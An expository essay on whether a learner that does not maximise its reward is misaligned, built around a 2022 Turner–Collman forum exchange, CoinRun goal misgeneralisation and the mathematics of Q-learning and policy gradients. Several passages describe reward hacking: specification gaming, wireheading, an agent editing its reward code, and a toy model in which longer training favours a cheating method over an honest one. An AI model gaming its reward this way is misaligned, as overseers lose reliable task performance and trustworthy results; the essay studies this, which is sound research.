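# Can a system that does not maximise reward be misaligned?

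## What are reward, innate drives and misalignment?

In the study of learning, reward is a signal that scores what a learner has just done and changes what it will do later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from this signal by trial and error, without being given the right answers. It grew out of psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from the consequences of their behaviour and engineers' mathematics for controlling a machine over time. The two came together in the late 1980s, and neuroscientists have since used the resulting equations to describe what certain cells do in the brains of mammals.

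The newer term "alignment" comes from AI safety. Roughly, an AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what its designers had in mind, and misaligned when it is trying to do something else. Many AI systems learn from reward, and human brains contain circuits that produce something much like it, but neither AI systems nor brains necessarily try to maximise reward. Whether a system that doesn't maximise reward is misaligned depends a good deal on what "reward" means and what the system is being compared with.

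### The reinforcement-learning loop

The learner takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, which is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. A learning rule uses that number to adjust how the learner will act next time, and the loop starts again from the new situation. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. It can be a lookup table, a large neural network or a set of reflexes. At any given moment, the policy alone determines what the learner does, and reward affects behaviour afterwards, through the learning rule.

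A single reward is a poor guide when the best action pays off late. The theory therefore works with the return, which is the total reward from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here each R is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.39 to the return.

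Small choices in this formula change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of a maze quickly, pays it 1 for getting out and nothing otherwise, and sets γ to 1. Every policy that gets out sooner or later now has a return of exactly 1, and the robot can wander for hours at no cost. With γ at 0.9, getting out on the fifth step is worth about 0.66 and on the twentieth about 0.14, so speed pays. (Charging the robot 1 for every step it spends in the maze would also do the job.)

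Since the return lies in the future, the learner has to estimate it. A value function gives, for each situation s, the return to expect on average from there if the learner sticks to its policy π:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | the situation is s and the learner follows π]

One common way to learn such estimates, written V, is to wait a single step, see what reward R came in and what the new situation s′ looks like, and move the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

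V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α is a small fraction. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turned out better than the estimate and negative when they turned out worse.

Textbooks tend to introduce reinforcement learning by saying that the agent's goal is to maximise its expected return. That describes the problem exactly, but "reinforcement learning" also names the methods people use on the problem, and what is true of the problem may not be true of the systems those methods produce. A learner can settle on something good enough, or never try the action that brings the most reward. It is safer to reserve the term "reward maximiser" for a system whose choices reliably bring it the highest return available, even when that undermines the task, and to leave open whether any particular learner becomes one.

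### The dog and the biscuit

Someone is teaching a dog to sit. She says "sit", and when the dog eventually happens to do so, she gives it a biscuit. In the technical sense, the reward is the signal that the biscuit's taste sets off in the dog's nervous system, not the biscuit itself. That signal strengthens whatever tendencies were active just before it, so the dog sits a little sooner next time. Reward in this role is a teaching signal, and it can work without the dog having any idea of biscuits.

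After some repetitions the dog also learns to expect a biscuit when it hears "sit". Say the biscuit is worth 1, the estimate starts at 0, and α is 0.5, a high value. The first biscuit produces an error of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises it to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. If the owner then forgets the biscuit, the error is −0.875. Many of the brain cells that release dopamine follow a pattern much like this error. They fire in a burst at an unexpected treat, don't react to one that a cue has fully predicted, and drop below their resting rate when an expected treat fails to come. So the brain's best-known "reward" signal seems to track surprise about reward rather than reward itself. The fit is imperfect, and not every dopamine cell shows the pattern, but most neuroscientists in the field accept the hypothesis.

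The dog also wants biscuits. It noses at her pocket, and it would open the cupboard if it could work the door. Its aim is the biscuit rather than a burst of dopamine, and it adapts its means to that aim. Stopping the biscuits is one way to see that the aim and the teaching signal differ. A dog that sat purely to get a biscuit would give up once it worked out that no more were coming, yet a trained dog may go on sitting long afterwards. It may be sitting out of habit, or it may have come to enjoy obeying, and the test doesn't settle which.

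Experiments on rats provide better evidence. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into learning, "wanting" (a pull towards something, with or without a conscious goal) and "liking" (the pleasure of having it). In one set of experiments, a lever slides through the cage wall just before food appears. Some rats run to the lever and gnaw it, while others run to the food tray. The lever predicts food equally well for all of them, but those that gnaw it will also learn a new task just to make it appear. In another set, rats learn that a cue comes before an intensely salty taste, which they dislike, and the cue repels them. The experimenters then deplete the rats of sodium. The cue attracts them from the first trials afterwards, although they have never tasted the salt when they needed it.

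The salt result is the more telling of the two, even though the evidence comes from the researchers' own laboratories. If the cue's pull were just a stored value of the kind the update rule produces, only new experience should have changed it. The rats had had none, yet their wanting reversed while the cue still predicted the same thing. Pleasure is also separate from wanting. Berridge and colleagues report that suppressing dopamine reduces wanting but doesn't affect liking. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, fits liking into reinforcement learning as a quick first estimate of a thing's long-run worth, which later information can cancel.

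The most important distinction for misalignment is between reward as a teaching signal and reward as an aim. In the usual formalism, reward is both. It "teaches and is the target", as de Font Reaulx puts it in slides for a 2026 symposium. De Font Reaulx proposes instead to treat reward signals as one kind of evidence among others about what is valuable. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, with no reward signal involved. Alex Turner made a related point about trained neural networks in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" but that this will not make the agent value reward above all else. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied to Turner that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to a forum question titled *when is reward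 ever the optimization target*.

### Innate drives and the steering system

The part of a learner that issues reward can't itself be learned from reward. In animals, it is inborn. Innate drives are tendencies an animal has without learning them, such as hunger, the avoidance of pain and probably curiosity. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter (last revised in January 2026) of an online series on brain-like AI, traces these drives to the Steering Subsystem. This is the inborn part of a brain, or the hand-written part of a program, that issues reward and other control signals. The value function is learned, and it can react to a plan that someone is only thinking about. A woman who smells bread and crosses the street is acting on a guess from her learned value function. Her Steering Subsystem responds when she eats the bread some minutes later.

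In brains, many circuits respond to food, pain, warmth and so on, probably without a master reward signal. The single number R in the textbook equations is a simplification that stands for their combined effect. This makes "the most reward this person could get" much vaguer than the highest score in a video game.

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what normally triggers it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a current into certain regions of their brains, and the rats pressed it often and for long periods. A program could do the equivalent by overwriting the code that computes its reward.

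Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, and natural selection favours organisms with more of it. Selection for fitness shaped the innate drives, but fitness is not itself a drive, and no circuit in the animal measures it. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a big spider, which is bad for fitness whether the animal sees it or only has reason to think it is nearby. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but they have no direct way to build one that detects an unseen spider, so the brain has to recognise that threat by generalising from the sight.

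### Outer and inner alignment

The reward a designer writes down may differ from what the designer intended, and what the trained system pursues may differ from that reward. Outer alignment is agreement between the reward and the designer's intention. Inner alignment is agreement between what the system pursues and the reward that trained it. If both hold, the system is trying to do what the designer meant.

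Suppose the dog's owner wants a calm dog at the front door, so she rewards it for sitting when guests arrive. The dog discovers that jumping up at a guest brings the command "sit", and that obeying brings a biscuit, so it jumps up at every guest. This is an outer failure, because the reward itself encouraged the wrong behaviour. Researchers also call it specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designer did not intend. Another dog was trained in the kitchen, where biscuits came out of a rustling bag, and it learned to pursue the rustle. In the park it runs after a stranger's crisp packet. This is an inner failure, or "goal misgeneralisation", because the reward was sound but what the dog learned to pursue matched it only in the kitchen. The second dog will usually learn from experience to stop, since strangers' crisp packets yield nothing. But *Reward Function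 Design* points out that for some plans, such as a plan to edit the reward function itself, correction after the event is too late.

The two terms have a second use, which causes confusion. *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, introduced them with an analogy in which evolution is the training run and the whole brain is its product. *The technical alignment problem* applies them to a different analogy, in which the genome is the code and one lifetime is the training run. Someone who loves sweets and doesn't want children may be badly misaligned with fitness in the evolutionary analogy but perfectly aligned with their own reward in the lifetime one.

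### Aligned with what?

A system is always misaligned with something, such as a person's intentions or values. *The technical alignment problem* uses the designer's intention, whatever that is, as the standard. It notes that other researchers use what a human supervisor wants done right now, the supervisor's values, or the values of humanity. An AI that only wanted to design a better solar cell would be aligned with its original design, but with nothing else in particular. Published definitions of misalignment also differ on which standard to use.

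So anyone judging behaviour has to state their standard, meaning the objective they judge it against, and the same behaviour can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a neutered dog might ignore a biscuit in a stranger's hand and return to its owner, who has called it.

- The reward signal: if the biscuit would have set off more reward than the owner's company does, the dog has fallen short.
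- Fitness: the dog will have no puppies whatever it does about the biscuit, so it has either failed completely or there is nothing to judge.
- The designer's intention: the owner trained it to come when called, and it came. (A wild animal has no trainer, and neither does a person in the relevant sense, unless one lets evolution play the part.)
- The system's own goals: if the dog wanted to be with its owner more than it wanted the biscuit, it did well by its own lights.

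*Reward Function Design* illustrates the same split with people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. They see themselves as sensible, but a programmer who had written their reward function would be worried, because an agent that avoids its reward, or edits it, is hard to predict. A 2022 exchange discussed such people directly.

An unimplemented incentive is what a system would be driven to do if it maximised some quantity that it doesn't in fact maximise. We can work one out for any system by picking such a quantity. For example, we could calculate how a chess player would move if she were trying to keep as many pawns as possible, and find that she falls far short of it, but nobody would hold that against her. Reward seems a better standard for judging behaviour than pawns, since it shaped the behaviour, and fitness shaped the drives that issue reward. But it isn't obvious that a system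 is at fault for failing to maximise a quantity just because that quantity shaped it.

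## Is a person who declines to maximise their own reward signal misaligned with it?

In 2022 Quintin Pope wrote on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI safety, that he had become a lot more optimistic about alignment in the past two weeks. He counted human values as two inner alignment failures, one with respect to evolution, because humans don't try to maximise their genetic fitness, and one with respect to the reward circuits that evolution gave us, because humans don't wirehead.

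People usually make this comparison to warn that if reward circuits left humans with values other than reward, training an AI on a reward might leave it with almost any values. Pope drew a more hopeful lesson. If human values came from an inner alignment failure, then such a failure is the only process we know of that has produced them. He still saw a problem, but he now wanted to find out which failures lead to values that people could live with.

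Pope offered people's liking for variety as an example. On his account, someone who has dealt with dogs has brain circuits for thinking about dogs, and these influence her choices in ways that keep the circuits in use. She would object to a future without dogs, even if something "more optimal" had replaced them. The same process would explain how people come to value new things as they encounter them. Pope had not yet published the theory, so it was still only a suggestive story.

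One early reply was that evolution had never aimed at human values, so running it again should not be expected to produce them. Alex Turner, who had read Pope's private drafts, agreed that most runs of evolution would not produce human values, but he thought the more interesting failure was between an individual's reward circuits and that individual's values. Joe Collman, another user, was not sure what an inner alignment failure could mean within a single lifetime, or what would define the goal that the individual was supposed to have.

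Turner's answer was the steering system in the person's own brain. Some people are hedonists, he wrote, but many are not, and those who are not are unaligned with their reward system. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The steering system encodes an objective.
2. Wireheading would achieve that objective better than anything else.
3. Someone who doesn't want to wirehead is therefore not trying to achieve it.
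4. That is an inner alignment failure with respect to the steering system, and something else must be guiding the person's decisions.

The last half of step 4 holds up even if one rejects the rest. If a person knows that an electrode would give her more reward than anything else in her life, and turns it down, then the amount of reward can't be the only thing that decides what she does. It may still have some influence. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, which he wrote after this exchange, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Whether she has *failed* at anything depends on the first two steps.

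In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) considered what it would be like for a person to want whatever their subcortex, the part of the brain beneath the outer layer, is trying to reward them for. He tentatively suggested that hedonism might come closest. But a person could want exactly what the subcortex rewards, such as eating when hungry and getting warm when cold, with no interest in pleasure for its own sake. Someone else could want the reward itself, whatever triggered it, and only this second person would have a reason to trigger it with an electrode.

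### Collman's objections

Collman suspected that the dispute might be only about words, but he found the terminology odd. He first objected that people have no objective reward signal like the one in a reinforcement-learning program. They take in a mass of input, have impressions, feelings and thoughts, and then act. He thought anyone who calls one part of this "the reward" needs to justify the label. If people don't maximise that part, don't learn to maximise it and don't try to, he would sooner conclude that the label was wrong than that the person was misaligned.

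Turner replied that the brain clearly produces feedback that evaluates behaviour and reinforces some of it, and that it doesn't matter whether this feedback is one number or comes from several subsystems. If it did matter, a designer could solve inner misalignment just by splitting the reward into parts, which is absurd.

I think Turner has the stronger argument here, since an agent that learns from two scores can end up pursuing something other than those scores just as easily as an agent that learns from one. But the number of signals does affect what "the most reward" means. Suppose one circuit responds to sugar and another to warmth. Cake in a cold room scores 5 for sugar and 1 for warmth, while a hot bath without cake scores 1 for sugar and 5 for warmth. Neither option has more reward until somebody sets an exchange rate between the two scores. Wireheading doesn't need an exchange rate,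 because a current that drove both circuits to their limit would beat the cake and the bath on both scores. So Turner can say that a person who refuses the current gets less reward than she could have, but he can't say the same of a person who picks the bath over the cake.

It also matters which signal we add up. Suppose we use the dopamine signal and treat it as a prediction error. For the dog that learned to expect a biscuit, the error halved each time, so the errors never add up to more than 2 no matter how many biscuits the dog eats, while its total reward, at 1 per biscuit, grows without limit. In this toy model, a dog that wanted to maximise the error signal would do best to forget each biscuit before the next one arrived. Nobody in the exchange meant this, but "maximise your own reward signal" could be read that way.

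Collman next objected that evolution favoured reward signals that raised fitness given how animals actually responded to them, not the signals that would have raised fitness in an ideal animal that maximised them. If a strong response to sugar made an animal gorge itself and a weaker one made it eat about the right amount, for example, selection would keep the weaker one. The resulting signal would already reflect the animal's actual habits. Collman said that nobody designed these signals to be maximised and that they only had to work.

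Turner accepted this and called it part of his own argument, but he didn't see how it bore on his point. His point was that the brain contains a criterion for grading behaviour, and that training against a criterion can produce a system that pursues something different. If he is claiming only that reward and values can differ, he is right that the origin of the signals is irrelevant. It becomes relevant once he calls the difference a failure. Signals that evolved in animals that don't maximise them may work only in such animals. In that case, a person who started to maximise them would be closer to malfunctioning than to succeeding.

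Collman's main objection was that a steering system might choose between plans by their expected total reward or by something entirely different. If it uses something different, the behaviour naturally won't match what the system *would* encourage if it used expected total reward, and he found it "just plain silly" to call the behaviour misaligned for that reason. Maximising expected total reward is then an unimplemented incentive, like keeping pawns in the chess example.

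Collman suggested that brains instead use something like reward in the moment. He might work rather than have fun because the thought of working was more rewarding just then, and he might refuse to wirehead because the thought of it was unpleasant. But he didn't put much weight on this idea, because the only way he could see to measure which thought was more rewarding was to look at which action he took. Measured that way, the claim that people do what is most rewarding in the moment can never turn out false.

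Turner also replied that trained agents don't generally maximise reward either. An agent that hasn't converged on the best policy, and doesn't search for the plan with the most reward, isn't maximising reward and may not be trying to. This is a serious problem for Collman if he means that only actual maximisers can be misaligned with reward, because an agent that actually maximises reward can't be misaligned with it.

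But he had already given a better reason for treating the two cases differently. Designers build reinforcement-learning systems to steer them towards a high return, so a system that falls short has failed to do something that somebody wanted from it. On this view, the difference between a brain and a trained program can be whether anyone had a purpose for the reward, even if both work in the same way.

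### The sugar circuit

Collman proposed that the objective a steering system encodes is whatever behaviour it tends to produce. Turner answered by imagining that he had a circuit that responds to sugar, activating when he is hungry and his taste buds send the right signal. If licking lollipops were the only way he could activate it while his values were forming, he would grow up to like licking lollipops. If he had instead met only chocolate, or only electrical stimulation of his taste buds, he would have learned to like that.

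Turner asked what the circuit's objective is supposed to be. On Collman's account, it seems to be licking real lollipops in the first upbringing and eating chocolate in another, although the genes and the circuit are identical. Turner found it more natural to give the circuit the same objective every time, maximising its own activations, and he pointed out that this is the optimal policy.

The example is a good argument against Collman's wording, because an objective that changes with every upbringing can't explain why the upbringings had different results. But its details are also a problem for Turner. His circuit activates only when he is hungry, and eating sugar makes him less hungry. To maximise its activity over a lifetime without tampering, he would have to stay hungry and keep a sweet taste in his mouth while swallowing as little as possible. A designer looking at such a circuit would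 probably guess that it was meant to get an animal fed and then shut off. Maximising the signal is a possible objective for a circuit like that, but a rather unlikely one.

Collman then partly gave way. He thought he might have been missing the point, because the lollipop-lover's tastes seemed to belong to a *learned* steering system, which is the outcome of any misalignment and so can't be the standard for it. Turner had meant only the innate one. Collman conceded that defending his definition would mean appealing to properties of the original, innate system, and that it was unclear what those were. But he kept the definition, and he still didn't think the innate system encoded reward maximisation.

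### Collman's test and the CoinRun agent

He ended by setting out what he would need before he called a system inner-misaligned with some quantity y:

- Under the conditions in which the system learns, we expect it to maximise y in the limit, that is, with unlimited experience.
- The system doesn't robustly learn to pursue y, but learns to pursue a proxy for it, so that under different conditions it no longer maximises y.

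He thought that people don't meet the first condition when y is reward. A learner can't find out how much reward a course of action brings if it never tries it. Humans have no mechanism that makes them sample widely enough for us to expect them to end up maximising reward, and there was no selection pressure for one to evolve.

An experiment published the same year shows what meeting both conditions might look like. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent received a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right-hand end of the training levels, and it became good at getting there.

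The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did pick up the coin, the coin may only have been in its way. In a further experiment, they moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, and the failure became much less common. So the agent could learn to go for the coin, but the original levels gave it no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

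If y is the reward for collecting coins, the agent seems to pass Collman's test. In the training levels, more practice brought it close to the highest return, which was reasonable to expect even though the learning method didn't guarantee it. In the altered levels, it pursued a proxy and missed the reward. This differs from an agent that misses the reward through clumsiness, such as by repeatedly falling into pits in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, reserving "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that keep their skills in the new setting but use them for the wrong thing.

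But the test doesn't tell us what y should be. If y is "getting to the end of the level", the agent meets the first condition just as well, because the coin and the end of the level always went together in training. The agent still reaches the end in the altered levels, so under this choice of y it isn't misaligned. Its training record gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. We prefer the coin because the researchers wrote a reward for the coin and kept using that reward to judge the agent after they moved the coin.

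Researchers fault the CoinRun agent for missing the coin. They don't fault it for failing to break into the computer's memory and write a high number where the game stores its reward, although a sufficiently capable program might get a far bigger number that way. The usual mathematics excludes such a move unless someone lists it among the available actions. Reward is a fixed function of what happens in the game, and "the most reward" means the most coins. Turner's objective for the sugar circuit is different because it includes any way of making the circuit fire. So even the CoinRun agent, which is about as clear a case of inner misalignment as we have, doesn't support the idea that declining to wirehead is the same type of failure. The person who refuses the electrode is more like a CoinRun agent that collects every coin and leaves the memory alone.

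The test also has a surprising result for Turner's own example of the child who grew up with nothing but electrical stimulation. Suppose he had so much of it that we would expect him to end up getting as much activity from the circuit as possible. If he then enters a world with sweetshops and no electrodes, he searches for electrodes and ignores the chocolate, so the circuit stays inactive. He meets both conditions of the test and therefore counts as inner-misaligned. The lollipop-lover who turns down an electrode doesn't, provided that an ordinary childhood with lollipops wouldn't have led to maximising the signal.

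A weakness of Collman's test is that it doesn't count bad learners as misaligned. Imagine a robot whose learning rule is so poor that it settles early on a harmful proxy and would never get near the highest return, even with unlimited practice. Nobody should have expected it to maximise its reward, so it can't be inner-misaligned in Collman's sense. Its owner would still want to say that something was wrong with its goals. This doesn't refute the test as an account of misalignment *with reward*, but the owner will need a different standard, most likely what she wanted the robot for.

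### What could a steering system's objective be?

In the exchange, the objective that a steering system encodes could be at least three things: the behaviour it produces, what evolution selected it for, or its own highest activation.

Collman's official answer was that the objective is the behaviour. Taken strictly, this makes error impossible, so the objective can't serve as a standard. If the objective of my sugar circuit is whatever it leads me to do, then I meet that objective whether I end up with lollipops, chocolate or an electrode in my mouth. In CoinRun, the reward produced an agent that runs to the end of the level. By the same definition, running there was the objective all along, and the researchers had nothing to explain.

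Collman's phrase "tends to produce" leaves room to call a person misaligned if she departs from what the circuit does in most people, but that test only picks out unusual people. A child who doesn't care for sweets would be misaligned with her sugar circuit, and everyone would be aligned in a society where everyone grew up on electrical stimulation. To exclude that society, we would have to say which upbringings are normal for the circuit, and the obvious way is to ask what sort of life it evolved for.

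Collman appealed to what evolution selected the circuit for when he said that reward signals only had to work. Presumably a taste for sugar spread because it led animals to ripe fruit and other sources of energy. If the objective is to get energy when the body needs it, people can again be in error, and the cases that count as errors are sensible ones. Someone who lives on artificial sweetener is in error, as is someone who stimulates his taste buds electrically until he starves. The person who declines the electrode and eats her lunch has done what the circuit is for, which is the opposite of Turner's verdict on her.

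The drawback is that the standard no longer has much to do with the reward signal. She is now judged by whether she achieves the signal's purpose, and the signal's strength is only evidence of whether she does. Collman himself found it strange to speak of misalignment with an objective that nobody and nothing was aiming for, even implicitly, and evolution doesn't aim at anything. Whether selection can still supply a standard is more a question about evolution than about reward.

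Turner needs a reason to choose the highest activation of the reward signal as the objective. This candidate has advantages over the behaviour, because it stays the same from one upbringing to the next and people can fall short of it. But the fact that a signal scores what people do doesn't imply that they should make the score as high as possible. The objective could equally be to keep the signal above some minimum, to keep it steady, or to use it to teach a child what is worth eating and ignore it after that. People could meet or miss any of these objectives too.

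In reinforcement learning, the optimal policy is the one that maximises expected return. Calling it optimal assumes someone has already decided that return is the thing to maximise, so optimality alone isn't enough of a reason to follow it.

When there is a designer, the designer's purpose is a better reason, but even then it doesn't always favour maximising reward. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner describes teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. He rewards it when its front paws are slightly off the ground because this helps it learn to stand up, although he doesn't value slightly raised paws in themselves. If the dog found that a half-hearted hop always earned a biscuit and kept doing only that, it would maximise its reward without learning what its trainer wanted to teach it.

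By then Turner had given up the premise that his argument against the non-wireheader needed. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he writes that the proper role of reward is to be a reinforcement schedule, not to encode an objective. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* rejects the strategy of writing down an objective and then getting an AI to care only about optimising it. He allows that some learning algorithm might reliably produce reward optimisers, which he says would "solve" inner alignment in the literal sense (the quotation marks are his). If a reward circuit encodes no objective, then a person who refuses to wirehead can't be failing to pursue one. Turner's new view is still consistent with his observation that people's values are not the same as their reward. It is also consistent with most of Pope's optimism, which depended only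 on that observation and not on calling it a "failure". Collman had said in his last comment that the label probably didn't matter to their broader points.

Maximising reward could also become a standard for a person if she adopted it as her own. A hedonist who is convinced that only pleasure matters, but is too squeamish for the electrode, fails by her own standards, assuming that the electrode delivers pleasure and not just craving. The woman who would rather look after her dog is not failing by her own standards when she refuses it.

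Reward reinforces whatever led to it, but whether a learner with enough time and experience would reach the maximum depends on what it tries and how its learning rule works. If people would eventually get there, those who haven't have merely stopped early, and the maximum would be more than an arbitrary number to hold against them, because their own learning was taking them there. Turner thinks no realistic learner would reach it, and Collman thinks humans wouldn't, but neither proved this in the exchange.

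## When does a learner come to maximise the reward that trains it?

For one simple kind of learner, mathematicians have proved that it gets there. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of a situation and an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner acts, receives a reward R and arrives in a new situation s′, it changes the entry for the pair it just tried:

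Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is the earlier update for V, except that it uses "max", the largest entry for the new situation. The estimate is based on taking the best next action, even if the learner then takes a worse one.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the theorem in full. With probability 1, the entries converge to the best achievable returns if:

- there are finitely many situations and actions, the rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less;
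- the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often;
- the step sizes α for each pair add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfies the step-size condition. If the steps shrink too fast, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, an estimate that starts at 0 when the true value is 10 levels off at about 7.1. If the steps don't shrink at all, the estimate never settles. With α fixed at 0.5 and a coin toss that decides whether the reward is 0 or 20, the estimate jumps above 10 after every 20 and below 10 after every 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the condition as a balance between tracking the truth and suppressing noise.

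The proof works because discounting shrinks errors. If the largest error in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9, replacing every entry with its expected target reduces the largest error to 9 or less. Doing so again reduces it to 8.1 or less, and so on. Endless exploration ensures that every entry keeps being corrected. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used a computer to check each line of the proof, partly because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors.

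In Zhang's version, the learner picks its actions by a fixed policy that never improves. The theorem is about the table, which would still converge if the learner acted at random forever. To maximise return, the learner also has to use the table to choose the action with the largest entry. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) confirms that this policy approaches the best one. But a learner that keeps exploring can't follow it all the time. If it picks at random between two actions one time in ten, it takes the worse one 5% of the time, however good its table is.

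### Which conditions fail in animals and large networks

Endless exploration is the hardest condition to meet. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) has to rule out traps, which are groups of situations that the learner can enter but not leave. A learner that enters a trap visits the situations outside it only finitely often, so the guarantee no longer holds. Death is such a trap, and an animal that tried every action in every situation would soon die.

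A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10⁹⁴ different passages of 20 pieces each, so no training run could include each of them even once. Large networks have no separate entry for each situation, and an update made in one situation also changes the estimates for others. This lets a network handle passages that were not in its training, but the theorem about tables no longer applies, and the network may have no setting of its weights that represents the right values everywhere. Even for the simplest estimates of this kind, which are weighted sums of features, the convergence results in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assume finitely many situations and actions.

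An animal that shrank its step sizes would often do badly, because its world changes. Suppose a dog had averaged its experience over 10,000 biscuits, so that its step size was about 1/10,000. If the biscuits stopped, the dog would have to go without an expected biscuit 10,000 times before its expectation halved.

A learner can still succeed without the guarantee, as the CoinRun agent did in training. But we can't conclude that a learner maximises reward just because reward trained it, without an argument about that particular learner.

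### Why an untried action goes unreinforced

Policy-gradient methods, which researchers commonly use to train large networks on reward, adjust the policy directly. In the simplest case there is one situation and a handful of actions. The learner holds a score θ(a) for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

The average reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b), where r(b) is the reward for action b. Raising θ(a) slightly makes action a more likely, at a rate of π(a)(1 − π(a)), and makes every other action b less likely, at a rate of π(a)π(b). Adding up what this does to the average reward gives:

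∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a)) r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b) r(b) = π(a)[r(a) − J]

The sum runs over the actions other than a. The last bracket is the action's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the learner's current average. So an action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. With many situations, the formula also includes how often the learner visits each one, as *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows.

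A hypothetical robot gets a reward of 1 for putting rubbish in a bin and 0 for standing idle. It would get 100 for pressing a button, but it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bin | 1 | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stand idle | 0 | about 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Press the button | 100 | 0.000000001 | 99.5 | 0.0000001 |

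The button's advantage is 199 times the bin's, but the push towards it is about 2.5 million times weaker. Even this assumes that the learner knows the reward for every action. In practice, it only sees the rewards for actions it takes. Over a million tries, the robot has about a 0.1% chance of pressing the button. If it never does, the button's reward of 100 never appears in its training. Its score for the button still drifts a little as the other two scores change, but it would drift in the same way if the reward were 100,000 or zero.

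With exact averages and unlimited time, the robot would learn to press the button. The formula never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and the best action has a positive advantage as long as the robot still sometimes takes worse ones. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a proof that the exact method reaches the optimal policy, but also that on some problems it takes exponentially long or worse to get reasonably close. This happens when the best action has become very unlikely, so learning to press the button could take far longer than anyone would keep the robot running.

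Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* applies the same equation to less extreme odds. Suppose a system can attempt a task in three ways: a method that always fails, an honest method that works 80% of the time, and a cheat that always works. Their average rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the system starts out using them in 90%, 9% and 1% of its attempts. The push towards honesty is about 0.065 and the push towards cheating about 0.009, so the honest method's share grows faster at first. Once the failing method has disappeared and the split is 99% honest to 1% cheating, the average reward is 0.802. The honest method's reward is now slightly below average, so its share shrinks and cheating becomes more common. The same reward therefore produces an honest system if training stops early and a cheating one if it runs long enough.

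### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must want.

His example is also a rubbish-collecting robot, whose trainer presses a button whenever it uses the bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, mostly things like "that is rubbish, so pick it up". The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but until then, thoughts about the button haven't led to any reward, so nothing has strengthened them. Knowing what the button does gives the robot no reason to press it. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason not to, since pressing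 the button would train it to care about the button instead.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, so it need not produce agents that aim for high reward. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the end of the level always accompanied reward during training. He also asks why an agent early in training, in a room that happens to be blue, should think "binning this will bring reward" rather than "binning this will make the wall blue".

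Turner argues that if the convergence theorems applied to people, people's own learning algorithm could force them to become drug addicts. The high value of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back through the table of values, one situation at a time, until they set off to get it. Real learners don't try everything, so he concludes that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

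That conclusion holds for the untried drug and the unpressed button, but it is too strong in general. In Geodesic's toy model the learner occasionally cheats, and training then drives it towards the highest reward, much as one would expect from the theorems. Turner accepts something similar. He writes that if an agent happened to press the button early in training, the answer would be to keep the button away from it until it could understand the consequences. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and he has defended it since.

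Another gap is that networks generalise: a network can take an action it has never tried in a given situation because it treats the situation like others it has met. In most cases this supports Turner's view, since a robot that learned to pick up cans will pick up bottles too. But if the robot learned to do whatever the scoring procedure counts, it might press the button the first time it saw one. Olli Järviniemi writes in a review of the essay that agents don't optimise reward by definition, but that it remains a real possibility that they will.

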